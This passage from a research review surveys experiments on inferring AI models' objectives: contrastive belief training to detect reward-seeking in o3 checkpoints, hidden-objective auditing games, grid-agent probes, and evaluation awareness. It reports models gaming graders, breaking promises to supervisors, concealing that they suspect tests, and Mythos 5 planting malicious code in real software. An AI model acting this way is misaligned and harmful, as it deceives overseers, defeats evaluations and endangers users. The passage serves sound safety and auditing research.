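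The most informative experiment concerns models that try to score well with their grader, the automated process that rates their outputs. In one example, a prompt asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Usually the conflict is less visible. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well and one that tries to do what the developers want behave the same way, and watching them for longer would not tell them apart.

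In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell such models apart by changing the models' beliefs. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

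Several details of the design keep other explanations out:

- The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply imitate them.
- The beliefs come from training because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt, or recognise it as a test.
- Each set of documents gives two parties opposite preferences. In early trials with only one party, the models assumed that others agreed with it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey EU law, and adopted the style.

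Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from an o3 training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

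| What the model believes | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was honest mostly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model could pass an honesty test whenever it believed that the test rewarded honesty. The measure also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model that another group had trained to cheat for reward.

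These results favour the view that intervention reveals what passive observation cannot. They also depend on access to the weights, because the observer has to retrain the model. The computation was manageable because the experimenters considered only four parties: the grader, users, the leadership and, as a control, EU law. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four parties and 4,950 for 100, so the number grows only polynomially. But if the model might care about any combination of 30 parties, there are about a billion possibilities, and testing the parties in pairs might not reveal how they interact.

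The method also fails to detect some differences between objectives. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. The definition of reward-seeking covers both, but the two models could act very differently once no grader had any power over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A large difference in the table therefore narrows down the objective without identifying it.

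Evidence from inside networks somewhat supports the view that weight access helps. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never mentioned it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. As with a maze agent that represents redness, this doesn't establish that pleasing the grader was the objective.

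Researchers can also plant an objective in a model and see whether investigators find it. Because they know what they planted, they can score the audit, which they cannot do with an ordinary model. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Højmark and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues used the same document-training technique to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and that the model then acted on those beliefs. A later auditing game by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" that severe, pervasive misalignment is somewhat unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models.

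A success in such a game would be evidence that recovery is feasible with the right access, but only for objectives like the planted one. Developers who plant an objective by ordinary training are not trying to build a cryptographic barrier, so the game tests cases that the critics expect to be easy. Objectives that arise by accident could be even easier to recover, or harder because nobody knows which possibilities to consider.

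In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the simpler problem of whether an agent pursues a goal that the observer already knows. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a fully visible grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open spaces to mazes. The model chose good moves less often on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout.

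The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it in 67% of runs. It succeeded in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

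An observer who saw only the moves could conclude that the model's objective gives keys a small value. The same moves could also come from a belief that a key might turn out to be useful, or from habit. This is a small example of the ambiguity between rewards and planners, and it supports the view that behaviour leaves the objective undetermined. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map, so some apparent mistakes may come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal.

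Access to the weights therefore helped to separate beliefs from goals. Computational hardness was not a factor, because the largest grid has only 225 squares and the algorithms for small worlds could list them all. Arghal and colleagues also doubt that the strongest positive results apply to language models, because those results assume that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and they don't expect language models to do either.

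### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments test models, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

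Models do not always mention such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, cites UK AISI tests in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An auditor who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness of tests had fallen between the two models, when it had risen.

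These findings support the view that behaviour in tests may not determine the objective. They fit the condition in Santos-Grueiro's theorem that an agent's policy may depend on signs of being tested. They are not evidence of a cryptographic barrier, because a model can behave well in tests without making anything hard to compute.

A high rate of suspicion also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of its real tasks, its suspicion would not indicate which situation it was in. If it suspected a test in half of them, an action that depended only on the suspicion could be up to 46 percentage points more common in tests than in real use. Auditors need to know both rates and how suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

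Anthropic has published a figure closer to this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigation of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

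Anthropic and UK AISI both found an earlier model, Mythos 5, to be the most aggressive they tested in a set of security experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because the models recognised the tests. Both explanations fit the improvement, so repeating the same tests would not settle the disagreement.

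A model can also mistake real use for a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people outside the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation.

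Taken at face value, that reasoning points to a false belief, like the delivery drone's bad map, rather than a harmful goal. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence that a false belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, although a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes while working. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real.
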